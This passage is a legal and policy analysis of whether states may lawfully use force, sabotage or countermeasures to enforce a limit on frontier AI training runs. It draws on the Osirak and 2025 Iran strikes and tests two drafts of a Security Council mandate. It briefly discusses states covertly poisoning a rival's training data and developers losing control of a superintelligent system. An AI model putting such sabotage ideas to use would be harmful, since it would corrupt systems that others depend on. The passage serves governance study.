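A state may use force in self-defence only if no practical alternative is likely to work (necessity), and may use no more force than it needs to stop or avert the attack (proportionality). It decides for itself whether an attack has occurred, and must report its measures to the Security Council immediately.

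Lawyers disagree most about how early a state may act in self-defence. The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. In the correspondence that followed, Britain and the United States accepted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The views that governments and lawyers hold today would lead to very different conclusions about when a state could act against a training run.

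| View | When force may begin | A rival's training run |
|---|---|---|
| The attack has begun | The attacker has acted, for example by launching a missile | No force before someone attacks with the model |
| The attack is about to begin | The attacker is on the point of acting | Force only if the rival is about to attack |
| The last chance to defend | The attacker is committed, and waiting would make defence impossible | Arguable, with strong evidence of a planned attack |
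| Prevention | The rival might be able to attack one day | Almost any large run would qualify |

Graham's manual cites Germany for the strictest view and France for the next strictest. Australia accepts force at the last chance to defend. Britain and the United States consider timing, the probability and scale of the attack, and whether there will be other chances to stop it. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted by Middle East Eye, says that most international lawyers find prevention "legally untenable".

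*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), written after consultation with British experts, is a widely cited account of the third view. On this account, an attack is imminent when any further delay would leave the victim unable to defend itself effectively. The victim may consider the gravity of the attack and the attacker's capabilities, but it must act in good faith and on evidence that others can assess. Wilmshurst rejects prevention partly because nobody can judge afterwards whether the threat was real. This objection is especially strong for AI, because if a government destroys a data centre halfway through a training run, nobody will find out what the finished model could have done.

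### The strike on Iraq's reactor in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and Israel claimed self-defence. Twelve days later the Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter in *Resolution 487* (1981). The UN Security Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), the American government saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and it held that force against a state is not justified merely because that state could destroy another.

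The Council also called the strike a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections. Iraq had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities, and the IAEA had testified that the inspections were working satisfactorily. If a country can pass its inspections and still lose its reactor to an air strike, other countries have less reason to let inspectors in. The same would be true of inspections at declared data centres.

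The resolution has limits as a precedent. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but set no amount, and it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The inspectors also considered Iraq compliant, so the Council did not have to decide whether an official finding of violation would have changed anything.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

Iran's case came closer to that question. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The two governments and their defenders offered three main grounds for the attacks.

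The first was an imminent threat. Israel told the Security Council in a letter of 17 June, quoted in Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025), that it had used "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The law professor Nicholas Tsagourias defends this reasoning in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). He argues that a country cannot usefully defend itself after a nuclear strike, so it must be able to act before one. He cites Iran's earlier attacks, its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, and a statement by the head of the IAEA that Iran was months rather than years from a weapon.

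Terry Gill, a professor of military law, replies in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack on anyone, and that talks with Washington were still under way. Without evidence of such preparations, he argues, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war. Just Security adds that Iran had no nuclear weapon and, according to US intelligence, had not decided to build one.

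Gill's argument is stronger. Tsagourias relies on Wilmshurst's list of relevant factors, but in the same principles Wilmshurst states that possessing weapons of mass destruction without a hostile intent to launch an attack creates no right of self-defence. Iran did not yet have any such weapons, and the estimate of months concerned how soon it could have one, not whether it would use it.

Israel's deputy attorney general also described the bombing as part of a years-long armed conflict. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany explore this reading in the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. But an armed conflict determines which rules protect soldiers and civilians, and does not give either side permission to attack. If it did, as Just Security points out, Iran would have been equally free to bomb Israel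 on 12 June.

The United States relied on collective self-defence, the right to help another state that is defending itself. *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025) gives the objective as destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and lists hostile Iranian acts over more than four decades. The collective self-defence argument fails if Israel itself had no right to use force.

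The American letter does not mention the IAEA Board's finding. The omission makes legal sense, because a finding that a state broke its nuclear commitments does not authorize other states to attack it. A finding that a country had exceeded a compute limit would not authorize an attack either.

The political reaction was much weaker than in 1981. At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, and several members doubted or denied that they were lawful. But the Council did not condemn the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so. Gill rejects the idea that a new right to destroy weapons programmes by force might be emerging, because almost all states would have to accept such a right.

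### Whether a training run could count as an attack

A training run is a calculation on computers in the developer's own country. Wilmshurst limits armed attacks to the use of armed force, and on that view even a virus that disabled a country's water controls would not qualify. Many governments now accept that a cyber operation can amount to an armed attack, but a run that has only adjusted a model's parameters has damaged nothing abroad. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American specialists in the law of cyber operations, similarly find China's development of AI extremely unlikely to qualify as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States.

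A government could make a better case if it had reliable intelligence that a rival would use a model to disable the government's nuclear forces as soon as training ended. The attack would be grave and there might be no later chance to stop it, so a strike on the data centre might be lawful under the view that a state may act at its last chance to defend itself. But the government would need evidence of a planned attack, and exceeding a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't provide it, since a company might exceed the limit just to sell better software.

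The law fits worst in the case MIRI fears most, where developers lose control of a superintelligent system. Nobody may have intended an attack in that case, and according to Wilmshurst, the attacker must have intended one. The International Law Commission recognises a separate plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if it did so to avert a grave and imminent peril. But the plea cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, and Gill notes that the ban on force is widely accepted as one. An unauthorised strike could therefore be illegal even if the training run it targeted endangered everyone.

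Drafters have some influence over these arguments. According to Graham's manual, a UN commission on atomic energy told the Security Council in December 1946 that breaking atomic controls "might be of so grave a character" as to trigger self-defence. An attacker could cite a similar sentence in an AI treaty to justify its attack. The treaty could instead provide that a breach of the limit is neither an armed attack nor, by itself, evidence of one. A country could still defend itself against a real attack, but a self-defence claim based only on the breach would be very weak.

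A mandate can also make force harder to justify by offering an effective peaceful alternative. An accuser can hardly call bombing necessary if inspectors can enter a data centre within days and order a pause. If the central body is deadlocked, however, the accuser can say that it has exhausted peaceful measures, as the United States said in 2025. The strike would still be unlawful without an actual or imminent armed attack, but many governments would find it easier to excuse.

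### Whether Council action suspends the right

Article 51 preserves self-defence only "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". One could read this to mean that once the Council has adopted a limit and set up inspections, states must leave the whole matter to it.

Few governments would accept that reading. In 1990 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq and, in the same resolution, affirmed Kuwait's right of self-defence. Graham's manual concludes that a binding ceasefire order suspends the right, while other binding measures end it only if they stop the attack. *The Right to Self-Defense Once the Security Council Takes Action* goes further and argues that states keep the right after the Council acts unless they have explicitly agreed to give it up. Iran made a related claim when Israel attacked it, telling the Council that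 it would keep defending itself as long as the Council failed in its responsibility.

The dispute matters less for a limit on training than it might seem. If nobody has attacked or is about to, there is no right of self-defence for the Council to suspend. If one country does attack another, with an AI model or anything else, a resolution limiting training FLOP will hardly count as an adequate response.

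The Council could do more by judging self-defence claims after the fact, since it can decide that the state making the claim was the aggressor. According to Graham's manual, it rarely reviews such claims, and the exceptions have concerned Israel. A permanent member that bombed a data centre could veto any judgment against itself.

### Countermeasures, suspension and trade controls

States can also apply pressure without using force. A mandate can restrict this kind of pressure more easily, because states may agree to depart from the general rules that govern it.

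Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state must suspend its countermeasures once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. According to the Commission's commentary, political bodies such as the Security Council do not count as tribunals. An executive council of governments probably would not count either, so sending a case to it would leave countermeasures available. To rule them out, the treaty would need an express rule like the World Trade Organization's.

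Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a party specially affected by a *material breach* to suspend a treaty towards the violator. If the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. A cap on training would probably qualify too, because a country that secretly trained a far stronger model could gain an advantage over every party that had obeyed. Every other party could then suspend the cap for itself and start training above it.

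Suspending the limit in response to an alleged violation would not be an attack, but a few accusations could bring down the whole agreement. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty substitute its own procedure. The drafters could require a finding by the central body before anyone suspends, or allow an injured party to exceed the cap only by as much as the violator had. But if the accused has a veto in that body, it might never make the finding, and honest parties would remain bound by a limit that their rival was ignoring. A right to suspend after, say, 60 days without a decision would reduce that risk. If the limit came from a Security Council resolution instead, a member probably could not suspend its duty at all, because the UN Charter requires it to comply.

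Sanctions and export controls are the hardest to restrict, because many of them are retorsion and break no legal obligation. A mandate could limit them only if governments promised to trade. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promised not to maintain restrictions on peaceful trade in chemicals that are incompatible with their obligations under it. A group of mainly Western countries still coordinates export controls, which it considers consistent with the Convention. An AI treaty with the same promise would lead to the same dispute over which controls were compatible. A more realistic clause might require governments to give reasons for their controls and to lift specified ones once inspectors had confirmed compliance. The United States would have little reason to accept even that without much better inspections than exist today.

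### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals will stop each other's AI projects whatever a mandate provides, because no great power will stand by while another builds AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, corrupt it through insiders or hackers, attack its power supply and, as a last step, bomb the data centre. Since each side knows this, each should hesitate to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and contends that it already exists.

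Agreements also have a role in the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks by mistake. They present sabotage as a reason for states to negotiate.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a rival that may hit back. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that year that the point at which sabotage should begin was too vague and probably too late, especially if AI systems were already doing the research that improved them. Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments may not see the danger in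 time, because a better algorithm leaves fewer traces than a new data centre.

A working mandate would partly answer Abecassis and Arnold. A FLOP limit is clearer than "dominance", and inspectors can see more than spies can, although they too might miss an algorithm. Inspections also create a new weakness, because a register of declared data centres is also a list of targets, so a secret site would be safer from attack than a declared one.

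#### The law on quiet sabotage

The ban on force may not apply to sabotage that causes no physical damage. Corn and Jensen think that *data poisoning*, in which an intruder secretly corrupts the data that a model learns from, would usually fall below the threshold of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, crossed that threshold, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

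The next obstacle is the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen conclude that poisoning could be coercive if its purpose was to dictate China's choices, but that carefully designed operations might break no rule. But France and the Netherlands hold that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty without coercing it, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule.

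A limit on training could weaken a country's legal protection against sabotage. Today each country is free to decide how large a model its companies may train. Once it has accepted a cap, it may no longer allow training above that cap, and a saboteur could argue that ruining an illegal run does not interfere with any choice the law protects. Drafters who want to rule out sabotage therefore have to say so. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. An AI treaty could extend such a promise to declared data centres, their power supplies and their training data.

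### What illegality costs

The four conditions determine whether unilateral force is unlawful. Whether states refrain from it is a separate question, and here the evidence is mixed.

Attackers have sometimes lost help because others considered their wars illegal. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted their military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal, according to Just Security. Other European leaders refused to join the effort to reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Britain's commanders had also insisted on legal cover before they would invade Iraq. Legal doubts were probably not the only motive in these cases, since a government that dislikes a war for other reasons will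 often object on legal grounds too.

The same events show how little the law could prevent. The refusals did not stop the 2026 war. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, despite Resolution 487, and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Western governments attacked Syria in 2018 after vetoes had blocked the Security Council. RUSI says that governments sometimes avoid a vote they expect to lose, as the United States did over Iraq, and that the June 2025 strikes should arguably have gone to the Council as well. A rule that only the central body may authorise force gives a government no reason to ask when it already knows the body will refuse.

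Other states may also tolerate an illegal act. Gill lists the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and perhaps the 2007 strike on Syria as uses of force that lacked a clear legal basis but that other states tolerated to some extent. In his view, a negotiated settlement was almost impossible in each case, and the states that acted used no more force than the emergency required. Other states might likewise tolerate a single strike on a secret training run after months of vetoed inspections, but probably not the bombing of a declared data centre during talks.

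On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that people lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and that the centres were still not working normally eleven days later. It was unclear whether any army had been using them. A government that bombed a data centre to stop a training run could cause similar harm to people with no connection to AI development, and would find it harder to show that its action was proportionate.

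Illegality seems to hinder an attacker most when it needs other countries' bases, airspace or soldiers, because those countries can refuse. It hinders a government much less when that government can act alone and in secret. A mandate that bans unilateral enforcement would therefore constrain a coalition planning air strikes more than it would constrain an intelligence agency corrupting a rival's training data. The agency needs no ally's permission and may never have to explain itself to the Security Council.

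## A layered mandate for frontier training, tested on four cases

The mandate below, which nobody has proposed, illustrates how much the wording of each layer matters. It is a Security Council resolution that binds every UN member, and it comes in two versions. The ambiguous version borrows several phrases from Resolution 1441 on Iraq. The explicit version takes its numerical limits from MIRI's draft and gives most decisions to a Compute Board of 21 elected states, which the Council could create much as it created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

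| Clause | Ambiguous version | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | States shall refrain from very large training runs that endanger international peace. | No State shall conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Jobs that exchange parameters or training updates are one run. Runs above 10²² FLOP need inspectors' written approval before they start. Every State shall give its authorities the legal power to stop a run. |
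| Monitoring | States shall cooperate fully with inspectors, who shall report any concerns. | Inspectors may enter declared sites at any time and other sites within 24 hours of a request, unless two-thirds of the Board vote to stop them. Their mandate lasts as long as the limit. |
| Determination | The Council will assess any reported breach. | Only the Board may determine a breach, by two-thirds of votes cast and within 30 days. Refusing entry is a breach. If the Board does not decide in time, it has found no breach. |
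| Provisional shutdown | States shall take appropriate interim measures. | The chief inspector may order a site to stop training for 5 days. The Board may extend this to 30 days by simple majority. The order is not a finding of breach. |
| Sanctions | Continued violations will have serious consequences. | Ten days after a determination, all States shall stop supplying AI chips to the violator. The ban ends when inspectors certify compliance, or after 12 months unless the Board renews it. After 60 days of non-compliance the Board may suspend the limit for other States. |
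| Force | The Council will meet immediately to consider the situation. | This resolution authorises no force. Only a new Council decision that names the target, area, purpose and end date may do so. |
| Implied or revived authority | The Council recalls its earlier resolutions and remains seized of the matter. | No breach, report, earlier resolution or failure to act gives any State authority to attack or sabotage a site. No ended or suspended authorisation revives. |

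Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on the Board. If both have seats and everyone else votes, a two-thirds majority needs 13 of the 19 votes, so seven states can block it.

| Layer | Ambiguous: who decides, and who can block | Explicit: who decides, and who can block | What a state acting alone could argue from the ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The inspected state, in practice | Inspectors, unless two-thirds of the Board stop them | It kept one room locked, so it did not cooperate fully |
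| Determination | The Council, or any permanent member by veto | The Board, or a third of its voters | The Council's right to assess does not exclude ours |
| Provisional shutdown | Each state for itself | The chief inspector, then a majority of the Board | Disabling the chips was an appropriate interim measure |
| Sanctions | The Council, or any permanent member by veto | They follow a determination without another vote | The Council promised serious consequences |
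| Force | The Council, though the text does not reserve the decision to it | The Council, or any permanent member by veto | The Council has met and considered the matter |

The explicit version contains a sentence against each of these arguments. A government that wanted to attack would have to rely on the right of self-defence, which no resolution can remove.

### How fast a run passes the limit

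Suppose each H100 chip works at 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The 40% is an assumption. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives these times:

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years rather than five for 16 chips, because they assume 50% of top speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A mandate must therefore specify how to count operations. Their draft counts the operations performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

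Clusters of 100,000 chips already exist. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska had the computing power of about 199,000 H100s in September 2026. It could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 904,000 H100 equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the time to 47 minutes.

An investigation that starts after the training run does cannot keep up with it. MIRI's draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has called for a visit. By then, a run on 100,000 chips would have used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have used 5 × 10²⁴ by the 36-hour deadline for the accused government to acknowledge the complaint, and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ by the five-day deadline for it to explain itself. After 30 days, the total would be about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

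Advance approval avoids this race. It also makes a breach much easier to prove, because inspectors need only show that a run above 10²² FLOP started without a signature, not exactly how large it became. But approval works only at sites that inspectors know about. At a hidden site with 10,000 chips, they would have three days to find the run before it passed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten months if the limit were 10²⁶. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous models.

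Punishment afterwards can still deter cheating, because gaining an advantage from an illegal run takes longer than breaking the limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause and estimates how long the weaker one would need to catch up in secret. In his example it needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, because both countries keep adding chips. Detection and response together have to fit into that time. A finding ten months after the cheating began would be soon enough if the cheating started with the pause, but too late if it started in month 12, when catching up would take 8.6 months. A mandate with fixed deadlines would become less effective every year, so its drafters should plan to shorten them.

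Gan also finds that inspectors need not catch every cheat. At the start of the pause in his example, a 32% chance of catching one in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, because the other country would then restart its own development and take away most of the gain. At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country stands to win and lose, and Gan assumes that every finding is true.

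### How often an alarm is wrong

Real inspectors would make mistakes. Suppose they monitor 200 sites, 1% of which violate the limit, and that they detect 90% of violations and raise a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites. All four numbers are assumptions. The detection rate has a rough nuclear comparison, since *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites IAEA assessments of about 90%, but the false-alarm rate has no such support.

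Two of the 200 sites are then guilty, and on average 1.8 of them set off an alarm. So do 9.9 of the 198 innocent sites. The share of alarms that are real is

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 15%.

Most alarms are false because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate alone from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 15% to about 48%. Perfect detection alone would raise it only to 17%.

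Inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking again, but that takes time. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, about 77% of the alarms it confirmed would be real. It would also clear some guilty sites, so inspectors would catch 81% of violators instead of 90%. If the check took five days, a guilty site with 100,000 chips could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in that time.

A provisional shutdown eases this conflict between speed and accuracy. Inspectors stop the run after the first alarm, and the Board judges the case after the second check. About ten innocent sites would lose five days of training, but their developers could save the unfinished model and resume from there. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion. If we also assume the site lasts five years, five idle days waste about $25 million of that investment. The mandate should probably offer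 compensation for a loss that large, but the harm from a mistaken air strike would be far greater. A government that bombed a site after one alarm would hit an innocent one about 85% of the time.

Inspectors may be able to leave the chips on and limit the data that passes between groups of them, as Scher and Thiergart describe. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep its fast internal connections but have only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The chips could still answer users' questions with existing models, but they could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Banks and hospitals that use the same data centre could therefore keep their AI services during the investigation. If inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, MIRI's draft requires the owner to power them off.

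The shutdown only postpones the hard decision. If the evidence is still unclear after 30 days, the Board has to let the run continue or find a breach on weak grounds.

### A permanent member exceeds the limit

Suppose the American government lets a company train a model on 100,000 chips for 30 days without approval. Under the ambiguous version, the United States can show inspectors part of the site and call that full cooperation. It can decide for itself that no interim measure is appropriate, and veto any Security Council assessment or sanctions. China might then sabotage the data centre and argue that the Council had described very large runs as a danger to peace and had promised serious consequences. That argument would be weaker than the American case for invading Iraq, because there is no earlier authorisation to revive, but China could still offer it to other governments as a legal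 justification.

Under the explicit version, inspectors would know within hours that the run had no approval. The chief inspector could order it to stop, and the Board could determine that a breach had occurred unless seven members sided with the United States. The United States could not veto these steps, though it could ignore them. The ban on chip deliveries would come too late to affect the run. It might also fail, because American companies design most AI chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of them, depends on the United States for its security.

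Washington would have more to fear from the Board's power to suspend the limit for other states. The Board could suspend it a little over three months after the complaint, well within the time that matters in Gan's example. China could then legally train models as large as the American one, but this would restart the race the mandate was meant to prevent. China would still have no right to attack, because the explicit version rules out any authority based on the breach or on the Council's failure to act.

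### A smaller state has a permanent member's protection

Suppose Belarus, an ally of Russia, trains a model on 10,000 chips and passes the limit in three days. Under the ambiguous version, Russia can veto an assessment and sanctions, as it and China did over North Korea in 2022. Another state would be more tempted to act alone than in the American case, because it might expect Belarus to do little in return. The attacker could argue that the Council had met, that Russia had kept it from doing its job, and that somebody had to impose the promised consequences. The governments that attacked Syria in 2018 also acted after Russian vetoes.

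The explicit version improves the outcome most in this case. Russia would have at most one vote on the Board and would need six other states to block a determination. If Russia failed to block it, the chip ban would start without a Security Council vote. The inspections would not need yearly renewal, so Russia could not end them with a veto.

Russia could still resell chips to Belarus in secret. The ban would also leave Belarus with the chips it already had, so it would restrict the next training run more than the current one. A neighbour that wanted to bomb the site could say that peaceful measures had failed, but the explicit text does not authorise it to attack on that ground.

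### A company breaks the limit in a cooperative state

Suppose a company in Japan starts two jobs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP each without telling anyone, and the jobs exchange training updates. The Japanese government wants to comply with the mandate. Under the ambiguous version, it has to decide whether 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is "very large" and whether two jobs count as one run, and the company can challenge its decision in court. Under the explicit version, the two jobs are clearly one illegal run, and each would have needed approval even on its own.

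The main obstacle would probably be domestic law, because even a government that wants to stop a run needs the legal power to do so. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that neither China nor the United States gives outside evaluators a continuing role inside a company during training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. In the United States, continuing access is only a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The explicit version therefore requires each state to pass the necessary law in advance.

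No one has a reason to block enforcement in this case, so both versions could work, although the ambiguous one would take longer. But the explicit version forbids a state to "permit" an illegal run, and the Board might decide that Japan permitted this one through poor supervision. Japan would then face an automatic chip ban even though it stopped the run itself. An added sentence could protect governments that report a run, halt it and secure the model. MIRI's draft already requires a state that discovers an illegal run to report it, halt it and not let it resume without approval. An outside government would have almost no case for acting alone, since Japan was already solving the problem.

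### The evidence of secret training is disputed

Suppose the United States accuses China of training a model on 10,000 chips hidden in a factory, citing satellite images, a supplier's invoices and a former employee's account. China says the building is a cryptocurrency mine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining such sources with inspections, because a satellite image alone may prove little.

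*How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Concealment makes sites harder to find, and the paper concludes that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. Steady power use day and night does not prove that a site is a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters show the same pattern. Nobody has publicly traced the owners of about a million AI chips, so China could not easily prove that it has no secret cluster.

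Under the ambiguous version, China could admit inspectors to the offices but not the machine halls. The United States would call this a failure to cooperate fully, and therefore a breach, as it did with Iraq. China could veto any assessment by the Council, but the United States could then make its own and argue that the text did not forbid it. The Iraq war shows the risk. Byers notes that American-led inspectors later found no evidence that Saddam Hussein had posed an imminent threat.

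Under the explicit version, the inspection would go ahead within 24 hours unless 13 Board members voted against it. If China refused entry, the Board could treat the refusal as a breach without deciding what was in the building. If inspectors entered and found only mining equipment, the accusation would fail. The hardest outcome would be if they found an empty hall with new wiring. The Board might reasonably let the 30 days run out, and a guilty government would escape. The United States might say it had secret intelligence that proved its case, but the explicit text would give it no right to act on that alone.

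### Adoption, unilateral claims and deadlock

Governments are much more likely to adopt the ambiguous version, because each could believe that "very large" meant larger than anything it planned to train. Recent agreements on AI are similarly vague. In autumn 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt safety controls and audits. They used the firmer word "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI was no more precise. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

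Neither version could pass at present, because neither the United States nor China accepts a limit on training. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development as fearmongering. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The explicit limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has this problem because, although it applies to everyone, a country that had already trained larger models could keep using them.

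The explicit version gives much better protection against unilateral claims. Byers quotes the British lawyer Arthur Watts, who thought governments may need only a legal justification that is "not demonstrably rubbish". Each argument in the last column of the table above might pass that test under the ambiguous text. Under the explicit text, other governments could answer each one by quoting a sentence. An attacker would then find it harder to persuade allies and its own lawyers, though the text would not physically stop an attack.

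If the Security Council is deadlocked, the ambiguous version produces no decision and leaves governments to argue about what they may do next, while the explicit version still leads to inspections, a temporary stop and usually a ruling. The explicit version works well against Belarus and fairly well on disputed evidence, as long as a third of the Board does not protect the accused. Neither version could force the United States to stop its own training run. In that case the explicit version also has a drawback, because honest states remain bound by the limit until the Board votes to release them.

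Drafters can combine parts of different versions. The Board's power to rule against a permanent member would be the part most likely to be vetoed, whereas the clauses on force and revived authority would take away little that a permanent member can openly claim. There is some precedent for clear language on force. According to Byers, the Council worded Resolution 1483 very tightly in May 2003 so that nobody could easily read it as retroactively approving the invasion of Iraq. Combining a vague limit with those two explicit clauses would do little to restrict training, but it would remove most of the arguments for attacking a data centre in the Council's name. The United States might still object, as it did in 2002 to requiring a second resolution on Iraq.
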